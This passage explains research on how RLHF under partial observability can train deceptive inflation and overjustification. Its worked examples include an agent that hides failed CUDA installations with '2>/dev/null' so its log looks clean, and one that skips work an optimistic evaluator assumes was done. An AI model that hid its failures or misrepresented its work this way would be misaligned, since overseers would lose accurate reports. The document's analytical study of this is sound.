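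### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A policy change can raise or lower each of the two errors, which gives four kinds of behaviour. Lang and colleagues call a change misleading if it raises an error and informing if it lowers one.

| Change | Kind | Effect on perceived value relative to true value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| More overestimation | Misleading | Raises it | Hiding dirt under the couch |
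| Less overestimation | Informing | Lowers it | Admitting that the dirt is there |
| More underestimation | Misleading | Lowers it | Cleaning where suspicious parents cannot see |
| Less underestimation | Informing | Raises it | Carrying the dirt past the parents |

RLHF favours whatever raises perceived value, so the dangers are in the first and last rows. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each of these two rows by comparing a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in their results is a policy with the highest true value.

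A policy exhibits *deceptive inflation* relative to the reference if

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) > \overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This definition follows Park and colleagues (2024), who define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The first condition represents the false beliefs, and the second represents the pursuit of another goal. Sweeping the dirt under the couch meets both conditions when compared with honest cleaning, since overestimation rises from 0 to 9 and perceived value rises from 6.4 to 7.

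A policy exhibits *overjustification* relative to the reference if

$$\overline{E}^-(\pi) < \overline{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Informing the evaluator is usually good, so the second condition counts it as a failure only when true value falls. The child who shows his parents the dirt removes all their underestimation but lowers true value from 8.8 to 7.6. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a PhD student meets their adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed but no planning gets done. The failure is named after an effect in psychology, in which people come to depend on an outside reward to keep working at a task.

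The formal definition of overjustification is somewhat wider than the idea behind it. Sweeping dirt under the couch reduces underestimation from 2.4 to 0 and lowers true value, so it counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation. But it doesn't inform the parents. Underestimation falls because the child no longer does any honest work for them to undervalue. Determining whether a policy really gives up true value to inform its evaluator requires looking at what the policy does as well as at the two averages.

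### The theorem and its proof

The central result, Theorem 4.5, is that when RLHF goes wrong in this setting, it does so in at least one of these two ways. Suppose observations are deterministic. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that maximises true value but not perceived value, and let $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ be one that maximises perceived value but not true value. Then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

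The bracketed numbers compare sweeping the dirt under the couch with honest cleaning, in the version where the child cannot show his parents the dirt.

1. By Proposition 4.1, RLHF selects for $J_{\text{obs}}$. Since $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ maximises it and $\pi^*$ does not, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*) > 0$. (7 − 6.4 = 0.6)
2. Since $\pi^*$ maximises $J$ and $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ does not, $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) > 0$. (8.8 + 2 = 10.8)
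3. The sum of two positive numbers is positive. Grouping the terms by policy gives
$$\big(J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - J(\pi^*_{\text{obs}})\big) - \big(J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*)\big) > 0.$$
The evaluation error is therefore larger for the policy that RLHF chooses. (9 + 2.4 = 11.4)
4. The identity turns each bracket into a difference of average errors:
$$\big(\overline{E}^+(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - \overline{E}^-(\pi^*_{\text{obs}})\big) - \big(\overline{E}^+(\pi^*) - \overline{E}^-(\pi^*)\big) > 0.$$
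5. Grouping the terms by kind of error gives
$$\big(\overline{E}^+(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - \overline{E}^+(\pi^*)\big) + \big(\overline{E}^-(\pi^*) - \overline{E}^-(\pi^*_{\text{obs}})\big) > 0.$$
(9 + 2.4 = 11.4)
6. At least one of these brackets must be positive. If it is the first, overestimation has risen, and by step 1 so has perceived value, which is deceptive inflation. If it is the second, underestimation has fallen, and by step 2 so has true value, which is overjustification.

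The proof also shows that the rise in overestimation plus the fall in underestimation equals the gain in perceived value plus the evaluator's loss in true value, so this sum is always larger than the loss in true value.

The proof in the paper's appendix reverses the inequality from step 2, which is only a slip. The restatement of the theorem there also omits the condition that $\pi^*$ does not maximise perceived value, and the theorem needs it. If the child always finishes in time and the parents are certain that a clean floor means the dirt is gone, honest cleaning and sweeping dirt under the couch both have a perceived value of 10, the highest possible, so RLHF may settle on either. Sweeping has a true value of −2, so the parents overestimate it by 12. It is not deceptive inflation, because it looks no better than honest cleaning, and it is not overjustification, because there was no underestimation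 to reduce. The theorem covers only policies that look strictly better than the best one, even though one that looks equally good can do as much harm. The hovering robot hand of 2017 would be another example of this if evaluators took every hover for a grasp and real grasps never visibly failed.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to have caused what it hides. Lang and colleagues give an example in which each run starts by chance in state $a$, $b$ or $c$. From $a$ the agent can go straight to $c$ or pass through $b$ first, and the evaluator can't tell $a$ from $b$. Suppose the rewards are −10 in $a$, 1 in $b$ and 0 in $c$. After a start in $a$, passing through $b$ gives a return of −9, and going straight to $c$ gives −10. If the agent passes through $b$, the evaluator sees two unclear states in a row and can infer that the run began in $a$, so the perceived return is also −9. If the agent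 goes straight to $c$, the evaluator sees one unclear state, as they would after a start in $b$. If they think the two starts equally likely, the perceived return is (−10 + 1)/2 = −4.5. RLHF therefore favors going straight to $c$, which hides the bad start but lowers the true return by 1.

Changing the signs of the rewards produces overjustification. If the reward is 10 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, going straight to $c$ has the higher return, 10, but a perceived return of only 4.5. The detour through $b$ has a return of 9 and proves to the human evaluator that the start was good, so a policy trained with RLHF takes the detour.

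### Training without a reward model

Many developers now train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts the language model to make the responses that evaluators preferred more likely and those they rejected less likely. The problem remains, because the mistake is already in the comparisons.

Lang and colleagues base this extension on a 2023 theorem by Hejna and Sadigh about *inverse preference learning*, a method that includes DPO as a special case. By that theorem, the method converges to a policy that is optimal for the implicit reward function that best fits the evaluator's preferences. If the evaluator has only a partial view, the return that fits these preferences is $G_{\text{obs}}$, as it is for a reward model. The resulting policy maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, which leads to the same two failures.

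Real training uses limited data and usually penalizes moving away from the starting model, so it may not reach the maximum of $J_{\text{obs}}$. Most of the proof does not require reaching it. Lang and colleagues state steps 3 to 6 as a separate lemma about any two policies where one has a higher perceived value and a lower true value than the other. The lemma therefore applies to a model before and after training. If evaluators prefer the trained model but it is worse than the starting model, it must exhibit at least one of the failures relative to the starting model.

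### Deception without intent

Under these definitions, a system can be deceptive without knowing anything about what its evaluator believes, which makes the term "deceptive" controversial. Filan asked Emmons whether that label should depend on how badly the evaluator reasons. Emmons considered a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of a person who, for some odd reason, concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. It would be fair to object that the robot was only trying to open the refrigerator.

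He replied that the definition ignores what goes on inside the agent by design, and that it matches ordinary usage best when the policy was produced by optimisation. Training won't favour opening refrigerators unless this earns approval. If people do approve more of a robot that opens them, trial and error will reinforce the behaviour, and the robot will keep doing it because of the false belief it causes. Lang and colleagues defend the word by arguing that the end result is the same whether or not the system wishes to deceive.

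The defence works for predicting what training will produce. It also means that an observed case of deceptive inflation is not evidence that a system plans to deceive or understands that it is deceiving. Other researchers, including Ward and colleagues (2023), include intention in their definition, and anyone who wants to know about a system's aims needs a definition of that kind.

### Compared with what?

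Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, so whether a policy meets them can depend on the reference. Emmons told Filan that the team considered many thought experiments while choosing the wording. In one, somebody wants to know which name is on page 79 of a phone book. An agent that does nothing leaves them with less accurate beliefs than one that reads the phone book aloud, but it would be strange to call the idle agent deceptive. The definitions avoid this in two ways. They count only errors about the return, which excludes facts that the evaluator doesn't care about. They also compare the policy with one that does the job well, which need not be the most informative policy possible.

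Filan pointed out that this standard still has odd consequences. A policy that causes false beliefs does not count as deceptive if the best policy causes more of them. And if the best policy happens to explain a lot that is hard to explain, an ordinary system that explains less could count as deceptive. Emmons answered that one could use a more realistic reference, such as a helpful policy that has not learned to teach so well. The team had considered publishing a template that let anyone choose the reference, but felt that the choice changes the meaning so much that people could easily make mistakes. The published definitions still allow any reference, although the theorem uses the truly best policy.

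Filan also asked whether the theorem would hold for other references, and Emmons believed it would not. The proof requires the chosen policy to have a lower true value than the reference, which may not be the case if the reference is poor. For example, if the reference is a child who always sweeps dirt under the couch, then a child who cleans and shows the dirt has higher perceived and true value, and exhibits neither failure.

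### Is overjustification worth its cost?

Filan was less worried about overjustification, since someone who fears that an AI system may be misbehaving, or who has to design the next version, might be glad if it puts extra effort into showing them what it is doing. Emmons agreed that it was not necessarily a new danger. He described it as a trade-off between being informed and getting the task done, and even as a hopeful sign, because the same process that can lead a system to hide its failures can also lead it to reveal its successes.

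The disagreement with the definition is smaller than it seems, because the theory assumes that the reward function includes everything the evaluator cares about. If that includes the value of being well informed, a policy that overjustifies is worse even after counting that benefit. Filan's point applies to benefits that the reward function leaves out, such as lessons for the design of a later system. Developers who expect such benefits could reasonably accept some overjustification.

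Filan suggested that overjustification is a downside of the evaluator's caution, since the agent has to prove its good conduct only because the evaluator thinks it might misbehave. Emmons agreed, and added that showing its work may also be how a system learns what people want, because people cannot give correct feedback on things they never see. Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, where people accept a loss to prove that they have some good quality. Emmons thought the two were similar but noted that in overjustification the evaluator bears the loss, while the agent scores better on its own objective.

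The evaluator's initial trust can determine which failure occurs. In the housework example, the parents' perceived return for a clean floor rises with their trust, reaching 7.6 when they think it 80% likely that the dirt is gone. The child does best by sweeping the dirt under the couch if they think it more likely than that, and by showing them the dirt if they think it less likely. The parents are wrong in both cases, because trusting parents end up with a child who always hides the dirt and suspicious parents with one who never does. Emmons said that evaluators could in principle choose their beliefs strategically to get better behaviour from training, but that the team had not yet analysed how training might reach a good balance.

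The argument does not depend much on RLHF. Filan suspected that the same trade-off arises whenever people pick what looks best from a partial view, even if no system is trying to look good. Emmons shared the intuition but wanted to check the mathematics. The lemma supports their intuition because it involves only two policies and their values, and it holds regardless of how someone came to prefer the better-looking one.

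## A worked example of an agent that controls its own log

An AI agent that works on a computer often produces the record people use to judge its work. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works through two examples, both small enough to check by hand, in which the evaluator sees only a log file and the agent chooses how much its commands write there. In Example A the agent can keep error messages out of the log, and in Example B it can add messages that the user would rather not read.

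### Example A: hiding a failed installation

Example A extends the earlier case of the agent that installs drivers and then either stops or tries to install CUDA. The agent now has a third option, which is to add `2>/dev/null` to the command that installs CUDA. This discards any error messages, so a successful installation still appears in the log but a failed one does not.

The rewards are the same as before: 1 for working drivers, 10 for working CUDA and −5 for a failure that the log records. A hidden failure has a reward of −5 − *r*, where *r* is a penalty for hiding, included because users cannot immediately fix a problem they don't know about. With *r* = 1, the value that Lang and colleagues use in their main training runs, a run with working drivers and a hidden CUDA failure has a return of 1 − 6 = −5.

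If the log shows only working drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure. The evaluator's *suspicion*, $p_H$, is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they see such a log. If $p_H = 0.5$, the log's perceived return is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| After installing the drivers | What the log adds | True return | Perceived return |
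|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs successfully | A success message | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the agent logs the error | An error message | −4 | −4 |
| The agent stops | Nothing | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | Nothing | −5 | −2 |

The evaluator dislikes a silent log but prefers it to an error message. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The value of each policy is then its average return.

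| Policy | True value | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA openly | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Installing openly is the best policy, but RLHF selects the one that hides errors. The evaluator overestimates the return of each run with a hidden failure by 3. Since failures occur in half the runs, the average overestimation error is 1.5, which is the gap between the policy's perceived and true values. This is deceptive inflation because both the overestimation error and the perceived value are higher than under the best policy.

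The agent could also skip the drivers, but CUDA always fails without them. Lang and colleagues check the three policies that skip the drivers and find that none ever has the highest true or perceived value.

### How much suspicion prevents hiding

Open and hidden installation succeed equally often, and their successes look the same in the log. The evaluator's preference between them therefore depends only on what they see after a failure. An error message has a perceived return of −4. A silent log has a perceived return of

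$$(1 - p_H) \times 1 + p_H \times (-4 - r) = 1 - p_H(5 + r).$$

Hiding looks better if this is greater than −4, which is the case when

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

With *r* = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so evaluators must be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before their feedback discourages hiding. At a suspicion of 0.9, a silent log has a perceived return of −4.4. The perceived value of hidden installation then falls to 3.3, below the 3.5 for open installation, so training selects open installation, which is the best policy here.

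The more an evaluator objects to hiding, the less suspicion they need to prevent it. The threshold falls to 0.5 when *r* = 5 and to 0.2 when *r* = 20. But if their suspicion stays below the threshold, a stronger objection means that hiding does more harm. With *r* = 20 and a suspicion of 0.1, a silent log still looks better than an error message, so training selects a policy worth −6.5 when the user could have had one worth 3.5.

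At the other extreme, if *r* = 0, the user doesn't mind whether a failure is hidden. Open and hidden installation are then equally good, but RLHF selects hiding unless the evaluator is certain that silence means failure. Hiding still fits the definition of deceptive inflation, because the definition requires the evaluator's overestimation to rise but does not require true value to fall.

### When an honest stop looks like a cover-up

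Now suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. An attempt is no longer worth the risk, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. *r* is still 1, and the evaluator's suspicion is 0.9.

| Policy | True value | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | −3.4 | −2.86 |

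Training selects open installation, even though its true return is 3.5 lower than that of stopping. An agent that stops without hiding anything leaves the same log as one that has hidden a failure, so a suspicious evaluator gives both the same low rating. An agent that attempts the installation openly produces an error message nine times out of ten, and the message proves that it isn't hiding one. Lang and colleagues call this "quintessential overjustification behavior". The evaluator underestimated the return from stopping by 5.4. Open installation removes that error, but it does so by producing a worse outcome that the evaluator judges accurately.

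Suspicion explains why stopping looks so bad, but in this example a more trusting evaluator would lose even more. Below the threshold of 5/6, training selects hidden installation, which is worth −3.4. No level of suspicion leads it to select stopping, because for a success probability *p*, the perceived value of hidden installation exceeds that of stopping by

$$p\,\big(10 + p_H(5 + r)\big),$$

which is positive whenever success is possible at all. If a hidden attempt fails, it leaves the same log as stopping. If it succeeds, it leaves the best log of all. It therefore looks better than stopping however unlikely success is and however much harm a hidden failure does.

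Suspicion alone would cause the loss if the agent could not hide errors but the evaluator believed it could. A trusting evaluator's feedback would then favour stopping. The perceived value of stopping is 1 − 6$p_H$, which drops below −2.5 once suspicion exceeds 7/12, or about 58%. Above that level, the agent would attempt a hopeless installation only to show the evaluator that it had not hidden an error.

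Experience may not correct the evaluator either. An agent that installs openly never leaves a silent log, so the evaluator never gets to check what silence means. When suspicion is 0.5, by contrast, the trained agent hides every failure and never stops early, so a silent log always means a hidden failure and the correct suspicion would be 1. If the evaluator learned this, the agent, retrained on their new judgements, would switch to open installation. Filan told Emmons that evaluators face the general difficulty of finding beliefs that are true of the agent those beliefs produce.

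### Example B: credit for work nobody did

In Example B the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as stopping after Python. The agent can instead use a verbose setting that also records success, but the user dislikes the extra output, which lowers the reward by *r*.

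Returns here are measured relative to stopping after Python. A quiet success has a return of 5, a verbose success 5 − *r*, and a failure −1. The evaluator's *optimism*, $p_D$, is the probability they assign to a quiet success when the log shows nothing after Python, so a silent log has a perceived return of 5$p_D$. The following table uses *r* = 1 and a success probability of 0.5.

| Policy | True value | Perceived value at optimism 0.9 | Perceived value at optimism 0.1 |
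|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The optimistic evaluator's feedback trains an agent that never installs NumPy. This evaluator sees a silent log, thinks NumPy is 90% likely to be installed, and overestimates the return by 4.5 every time. The sceptical evaluator's feedback trains an agent that installs NumPy but produces needless output. This is overjustification, and it lowers the return by 0.5.

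Both evaluators miss the best policy, quiet installation, and so would anyone in between. Stopping always leaves a silent log, whereas quiet installation leaves one only when it succeeds and otherwise leaves an error. So stopping always looks better. The evaluator's optimism only determines whether training selects stopping or verbose installation. For a success probability *p*, verbose installation has a perceived value of

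$$p(5 - r) - (1 - p) = p(6 - r) - 1,$$

and stopping has a perceived value of 5$p_D$. Training therefore selects stopping when

$$p_D > \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}.$$

With *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the threshold is 0.3. An evaluator who thinks silence probably means that NumPy is missing, with a 40% chance that it is installed, will still end up with an agent that skips the installation.

The agent in Example A creates a blind spot by removing errors from the log. In Example B, the installer's default setting creates the blind spot. The agent that stops has an accurate log of everything it did, and the overestimation comes entirely from the evaluator's generous guess. The definition of deceptive inflation covers both cases. For someone who wants NumPy, the result is arguably worse in Example B, because the agent doesn't try to install it.

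With these numbers, it is better for the evaluator to be too sceptical than too optimistic, since needless output lowers the return by 0.5 and a skipped installation lowers it by 2. The threshold depends on the output penalty *r*. If *r* rises to 4, the threshold falls to zero, and training selects stopping if the evaluator sees even a slight chance that NumPy is installed. If a success message carries no penalty, the threshold is 0.4, and any evaluator whose optimism is below that gets the full value of 2. A short confirmation message could therefore replace much of the guesswork that Example B requires of the evaluator.

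### Do trained agents follow the thresholds?

Lang and colleagues also ran RLHF on both examples. A program supplied the feedback, using the exact probability that an evaluator with the given beliefs would make each choice. The reward model was a list of rewards, one for each state. A standard fitting procedure adjusted the list over 113,400 updates to match the choices between trajectories. Lang and colleagues then used value iteration, which calculates the best policy for a given set of rewards, to find out what an agent would do with the learned rewards.

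They trained ten times on each of four cases from the calculations above: Example A with even odds and a suspicion of 0.5, Example A with long odds and a suspicion of 0.9, and Example B with each of the two evaluators. Every run produced the policy that the arithmetic predicts.

At other settings, training may not follow the thresholds exactly, because a reward model that adds up rewards for single states cannot always represent perceived return. In Example A, rewards for single states can reproduce every perceived return exactly, because Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is equally suspicious of a silent log whether or not it shows working drivers.

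In Example B, no set of state rewards fits all the perceived returns unless the evaluator's optimism is zero. The model has to give credit for a silent log after Python is installed, most naturally through the reward for the state in which Python is installed. But the agent also passes through that state when NumPy goes on to fail, so that failure gets too much credit. Lowering the reward for the failure state would correct this, but the agent can also reach that state without installing Python, and its score would then be too low. When two policies look almost equally good, even a small misfit could change which one is chosen.

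The simulations test how an evaluator's beliefs affect the trained policy. Because the feedback had no sampling noise and value iteration finds the best policy for the learned rewards, neither too few comparisons nor a poor search can explain the failures. But no person judged a log, so the simulations provide no evidence about how suspicious or optimistic real evaluators are. The agent also didn't have to discover `2>/dev/null` by trial and error among thousands of possible commands, as a language model might.

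In his online post about the paper, Lang asks whether partial observability causes problems only for weak models, which cannot earn approval by honestly improving, or also for more advanced ones. If the agent's installations succeed 90% of the time instead of 50%, and the evaluator's beliefs stay the same, the loss shrinks in Example A but grows in Example B. In Example A with a suspicion of 0.5, the loss from hiding errors falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because the agent has fewer failures to hide. In Example B with an optimism of 0.9, the agent still stops after Python, and the loss rises from 2 to 4.4 because the installation it skips is now more likely to succeed.

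## When maximising perceived return also maximises true return

Training on perceived return can still produce the best policy. In Example A, where an installation agent can hide error messages, training produced the best policy when the evaluator's suspicion was 0.9 and the odds of success were even, although the evaluator still slightly overrated the policy that hides errors. Perceived and true return can agree on every trajectory, on the average over each policy's trajectories, or only on which policy is best. Each condition is weaker than the one before.

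### Agreement on every trajectory

If perceived return equals true return for every trajectory, a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. An evaluator who sees everything and judges it correctly meets this condition.

An evaluator who doesn't observe everything can also meet this condition. In Example A, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the command would have hidden an error. Let $p_W$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to the open version, in which an error would not have been hidden. Both versions have a return of 11, so the perceived return is $11p_W + 11(1 - p_W) = 11$ whatever the evaluator believes. But a silent log may come from stopping, which has a return of 1, or from a hidden failure, which has a return of −5, so no single perceived return is correct for both.

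Perceived return depends only on what the evaluator sees, so runs that look the same get the same rating. The ratings can all be correct only if runs that look the same are equally good. That condition is also sufficient if the evaluator never believes an explanation that contradicts what they saw, which Lang and colleagues assume in their installation examples. The evaluator therefore has to see whatever affects the return, but can miss everything else. For example, parents who want a clean house don't need to know which bin the dirt went into.

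A uniform distortion is also harmless. An evaluator who rates every run 3 points too high, or who sees every difference at half its size, still ranks the policies correctly, just as the unknown constant and scale did not change the ranking under full observation.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

An evaluator's mistakes about individual runs can also cancel out. Suppose the agent in Example A flips a coin after installing the drivers. On heads it stops, and on tails it tries to install CUDA and hides any error. Half of these attempts succeed, and the penalty for hiding is $r = 1$.

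In four typical runs, two stop, one succeeds and one fails silently. The two that stop and the one that fails all leave silent logs, so the correct suspicion is 1/3. This gives a silent log a perceived return of 1 − 6/3 = −1. That is 2 too low for each run that stopped and 4 too high for the run that failed, so the errors cancel. The true returns are 1, 1, 11 and −5, and the perceived returns are −1, −1, 11 and −1, so both average 2.

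Maximising perceived return always maximises true return if the evaluator knows the policy $\pi$, how the environment responds to each action and what each state looks like, and reasons perfectly from this knowledge (Lang and colleagues, Proposition D.1). Observations may be random here, so let $P(\vec{o} \mid \vec{s})$ be the probability that the trajectory $\vec{s}$ produces the observations $\vec{o}$, and let $B^\pi(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ be the belief that such an evaluator forms after seeing $\vec{o}$. Then $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$.

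1. Let $P^\pi(\vec{o})$ be the overall probability of seeing $\vec{o}$ when the agent follows $\pi$. Perceived value is the average of the evaluator's ratings:
$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{o}} P^\pi(\vec{o}) \sum_{\vec{s}} G(\vec{s})\, B^\pi(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o}).$$
2. By Bayes' rule, $P^\pi(\vec{o})\, B^\pi(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o}) = P^\pi(\vec{s})\, P(\vec{o} \mid \vec{s})$. The evaluator's belief obeys this rule because it uses the real policy and the real environment.
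3. Substituting this and reordering the sums gives
$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} P^\pi(\vec{s})\, G(\vec{s}) \sum_{\vec{o}} P(\vec{o} \mid \vec{s}).$$
4. The probabilities $P(\vec{o} \mid \vec{s})$ add up to 1 over all observations, so the last sum drops out and what remains is $J(\pi)$.

Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and no other result in the paper depends on them. They also point out that such an evaluator could calculate the policy's average return directly, without observing anything. The proposition therefore guarantees little about training. An evaluator who kept their eyes shut while the coin-flipping agent ran would rate every run at 2, the correct average. But they would have no basis for preferring one run to another, so their feedback would contain no information about how to improve the policy.

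### Why correct beliefs stop being correct

The belief in Proposition D.1 changes whenever the policy changes, but a reward model learns from judgements people have already made and keeps applying them as the agent's behaviour changes.

Suppose developers collect comparisons of runs from the coin-flipping agent. In half of the runs the agent stops, and in the other half it installs with hidden errors. The evaluator, with a suspicion of 1/3, is perfectly calibrated for these data. The reward model learns the evaluator's judgements without error, and the agent then searches for the policy with the highest perceived value.

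| Policy | True value | Perceived value at a suspicion of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin between stopping and hidden installation | 2 | 2 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 5 |

Training selects hidden installation, which has a true value of 3, although open installation would have given 3.5. The evaluator was right about the average of the two policies in the data, but underrated one by 2 and overrated the other by 2, and optimisation picked the overrated one. The old judgements are now out of date, because every silent log now comes from a run with a hidden failure.

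More data from the same agent would not help, because a suspicion of 1/3 is already correct for that agent. Data from a different mixture of policies might. If a fraction $q$ of the runs come from hidden installation and the rest from stopping, the calibrated suspicion is

$$\frac{q/2}{q/2 + (1 - q)} = \frac{q}{2 - q}.$$

With $r = 1$, training stops favouring hidden errors only when suspicion exceeds 5/6. This requires $q > 10/11$, so the evaluator would have to learn from an agent that already hides more than 10 in 11 of its errors. Adding runs of open installation does not change this, because those runs never leave a silent log.

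An evaluator who doesn't know the policy can still start by assigning a probability to each policy it might be. Lang and colleagues describe how an ideal reasoner would update these probabilities, along with their beliefs about the state of the world, after each observation. If the starting probabilities match how often each policy really occurs, the argument behind Proposition D.1 guarantees that perceived value is correct on average over those policies. It doesn't guarantee that the perceived value of any single policy is correct, which matters because training needs to compare policies.

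Telling the evaluator which policy produced each log would solve the problem in this case. They would rate a silent log at 1 if it came from an agent that always stops and at −5 from one that hides its errors. Collecting new judgements after each round of training would also switch the agent to open installation, but only while the evaluator stays suspicious without seeing more silent logs. If their suspicion falls back below 5/6, the next round of training will again select the policy that hides errors.

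### When only the best policy has to win

Training can succeed even if the evaluator is wrong about the value of every policy, as long as the best one still looks best. A bound on the possible loss follows directly from the definitions. (This is a derivation, not a theorem from the 2024 paper.) Write $\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ for the evaluation error of a policy. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest true value and $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ the policy that RLHF selects. Substituting $J = J_{\text{obs}} - \Delta$ into the regret gives

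$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) = \Delta(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*) - \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big].$$

The square bracket cannot be negative, because $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ has the highest perceived value of all. Therefore

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) \le \Delta(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*).$$

The regret is at most the evaluation error of the chosen policy minus that of the best policy. In Example A with even odds and a suspicion of 0.5, the evaluator overrates the chosen policy, hidden installation, by 1.5 and judges the best one, open installation, correctly. The bound is therefore 1.5, and the actual regret is 0.5. With long odds and a suspicion of 0.9, the evaluator judges the chosen policy correctly but underrates the best one, stopping, by 5.4, so the bound is 5.4 and the actual regret is 3.5.

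Only the difference between the two errors matters. Overrating every policy by 100 causes no regret, but overrating a single bad policy by 4 while judging the rest correctly can cause regret of up to almost 4. If the evaluation errors of all policies lie within a range of width $w$, the regret cannot exceed $w$. This also supports measuring an agent's effect on the evaluator against the best policy rather than perfect knowledge. Emmons told Filan that the reference policy serves partly as a baseline level of human error, and the theory does not require that baseline to be zero.

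The same algebra gives a condition for training to find the best policy. For every other policy $\pi$, the best policy's lead must be larger than the evaluator's bias towards $\pi$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) > \Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*).$$

With even odds in Example A, the true return of open installation is 0.5 higher than that of hidden installation. At a suspicion of 0.5, the bias towards hiding is 1.5, which is enough to make the evaluator prefer hidden installation. At 0.9 the bias is only 0.3, so the evaluator still overrates hidden installation but prefers open installation. Small errors are therefore harmless when the best policy is much better than the others, but they can change which policy is chosen when two are almost equally good. Choosing the wrong one then loses little true return, provided that the error is small for every policy.

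*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) derives a bound for a related case, in which the evaluator and the agent disagree by $\delta$ about the value of one action in one state. It assumes that the evaluator makes no random errors in choosing and that the trained policy is consistent with all of those choices, so that in each state the agent takes the action the evaluator believes is best. Under these assumptions, the disagreement matters only if it changes which action ranks first, which can happen only if the two actions' values differ by no more than $\delta$.

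### Being misled and losing value are separate

Example D.7 of Lang and colleagues shows that evaluators can lose value without misjudging the policy that training selects, and vice versa. An agent chooses once among four actions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which normally lead to outcomes of the same names. Outcomes *a* and *b* look alike, and so do *c* and *d*. The evaluator thinks the two outcomes in each pair are equally likely. In each case, one of the actions sometimes leads to a different outcome. The example specifies only the order of the rewards, so the numbers below are one possible choice.

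| Rewards of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Slip | Selected action | Its true value | Its perceived value | Best action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −20, 4, 2 | *d* leads to *b* 10% of the time | *c* | 4 | 3 | *a* | 6 |
| 10, −20, 4, 12 | *d* leads to *b* 10% of the time | *c* | 4 | 8 | *a* | 6 |
| 10, 6, 2, −10 | *a* leads to *d* 50% of the time | *b* | 6 | 8 | *b* | 0 |
| 10, 6, 2, −10 | *b* leads to *d* 50% of the time | *a* | 10 | 8 | *a* | 0 |

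In the first row, outcomes *a* and *b* share a perceived return of (10 − 20)/2 = −5, and *c* and *d* share one of (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Training therefore favours *c* and *d*, and it selects *c* because *d* occasionally leads to an outcome that looks bad. The true return of *c* is 4, which is higher than its perceived return but 6 lower than the true return of *a*. The evaluator cannot distinguish *a* from *b*, whose true return is −20.

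Only the reward of *d* changes in the second row. Action *c* is now worse than it seems, but training selects it for the same reason as before, and the loss is again 6. Lang and colleagues infer that RLHF favours whatever looks good, rather than misleading actions as such. The reward of an outcome that never occurs can affect whether the selected action looks better or worse than it is.

In the third row, the evaluator overrates the selected action, *b*, by 2 because they mistake half of what they see for the slightly better outcome *a*. This loses no true return, since *b* is the best choice. Action *a* would be better if it worked reliably, but it ends in *d* half the time and is worth 0 on average. In the last row, the evaluator underrates the selected action, which is also the best one.

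This limits what developers can learn from checking a trained agent's work. If they carefully audited the agent in the first situation, they would find that it does better than its evaluators thought, averaging 4 instead of 3. They would not learn that another action was worth 10, because the agent never takes it. To discover the loss, they would also have to check the runs that evaluators rated poorly.

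### When no way of answering helps

In the first two rows, the evaluator could have avoided ruling out the best action by being more optimistic about the pair that contains it. That is not always possible, as in the earlier case of the child whose honest cleaning sometimes runs out of time. Example D.4 of Lang and colleagues has the same structure, and adding numbers to it shows how much the evaluator can lose.

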